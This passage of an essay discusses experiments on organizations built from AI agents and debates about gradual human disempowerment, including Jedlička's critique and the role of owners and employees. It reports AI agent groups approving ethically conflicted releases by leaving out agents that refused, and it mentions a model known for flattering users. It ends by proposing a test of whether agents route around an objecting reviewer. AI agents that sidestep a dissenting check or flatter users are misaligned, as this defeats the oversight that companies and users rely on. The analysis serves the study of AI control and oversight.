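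The experiment compares AI organizations with single AI agents, not with organizations of people. Human staff also divide up their work, as in the imaginary company whose data and safety teams together approved a version that everyone wanted to hold back, and they also learn which colleagues to leave off an email. The researchers chose assignments in which ethics and profit conflict, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. The results do undermine the hope that replacing a company's staff with well-behaved models will make the company behave well. If Yudkowsky is right that people restrain companies by refusing to go along, it matters that these AI organizations carried on without the agents that refused.

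In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people would do about it. He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he says, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. History contains few precedents for such passivity. People organize, strike, pass laws and change their minds about technologies, and they may do so before the feared event happens. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation that companies will soon stop needing people could provoke a conflict while companies still need them.

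Jedlička's criticism is persuasive against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't establish that opposition would succeed. He offers his historical examples as illustrations, to widen the range of futures that people consider rather than to predict one. Success would depend heavily on timing, because workers can strike only while their employer needs their work, although they can vote and sue for longer. Jedlička also lists attachment among the forces that will shape how people respond to AI, but attachment to chatbots may work in the companies' favor. Users protested against the retirement of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering them, whereas the states that sued Meta were trying to reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps.

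Even a company without employees would probably have owners. Shareholders and directors would want to keep control and could vote accordingly, so some people could still refuse to go along with what the company does. But owners mostly protect their own interests. In today's companies, users who become dependent on a chatbot rely partly on employees who act on conscience even though it isn't their job, such as an engineer who reads an alarming conversation and objects. A board that meets four times a year is unlikely to read that conversation. Competitors may not help much either, because a rival that also wants to retain users has no reason to complain about how others do it.

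A company that relies on models to review its releases could test how much those reviews still restrain it by submitting a version that its own rules clearly forbid. It could then watch whether one reviewer's objection stops the release or the other agents find a way to approve it without that reviewer.
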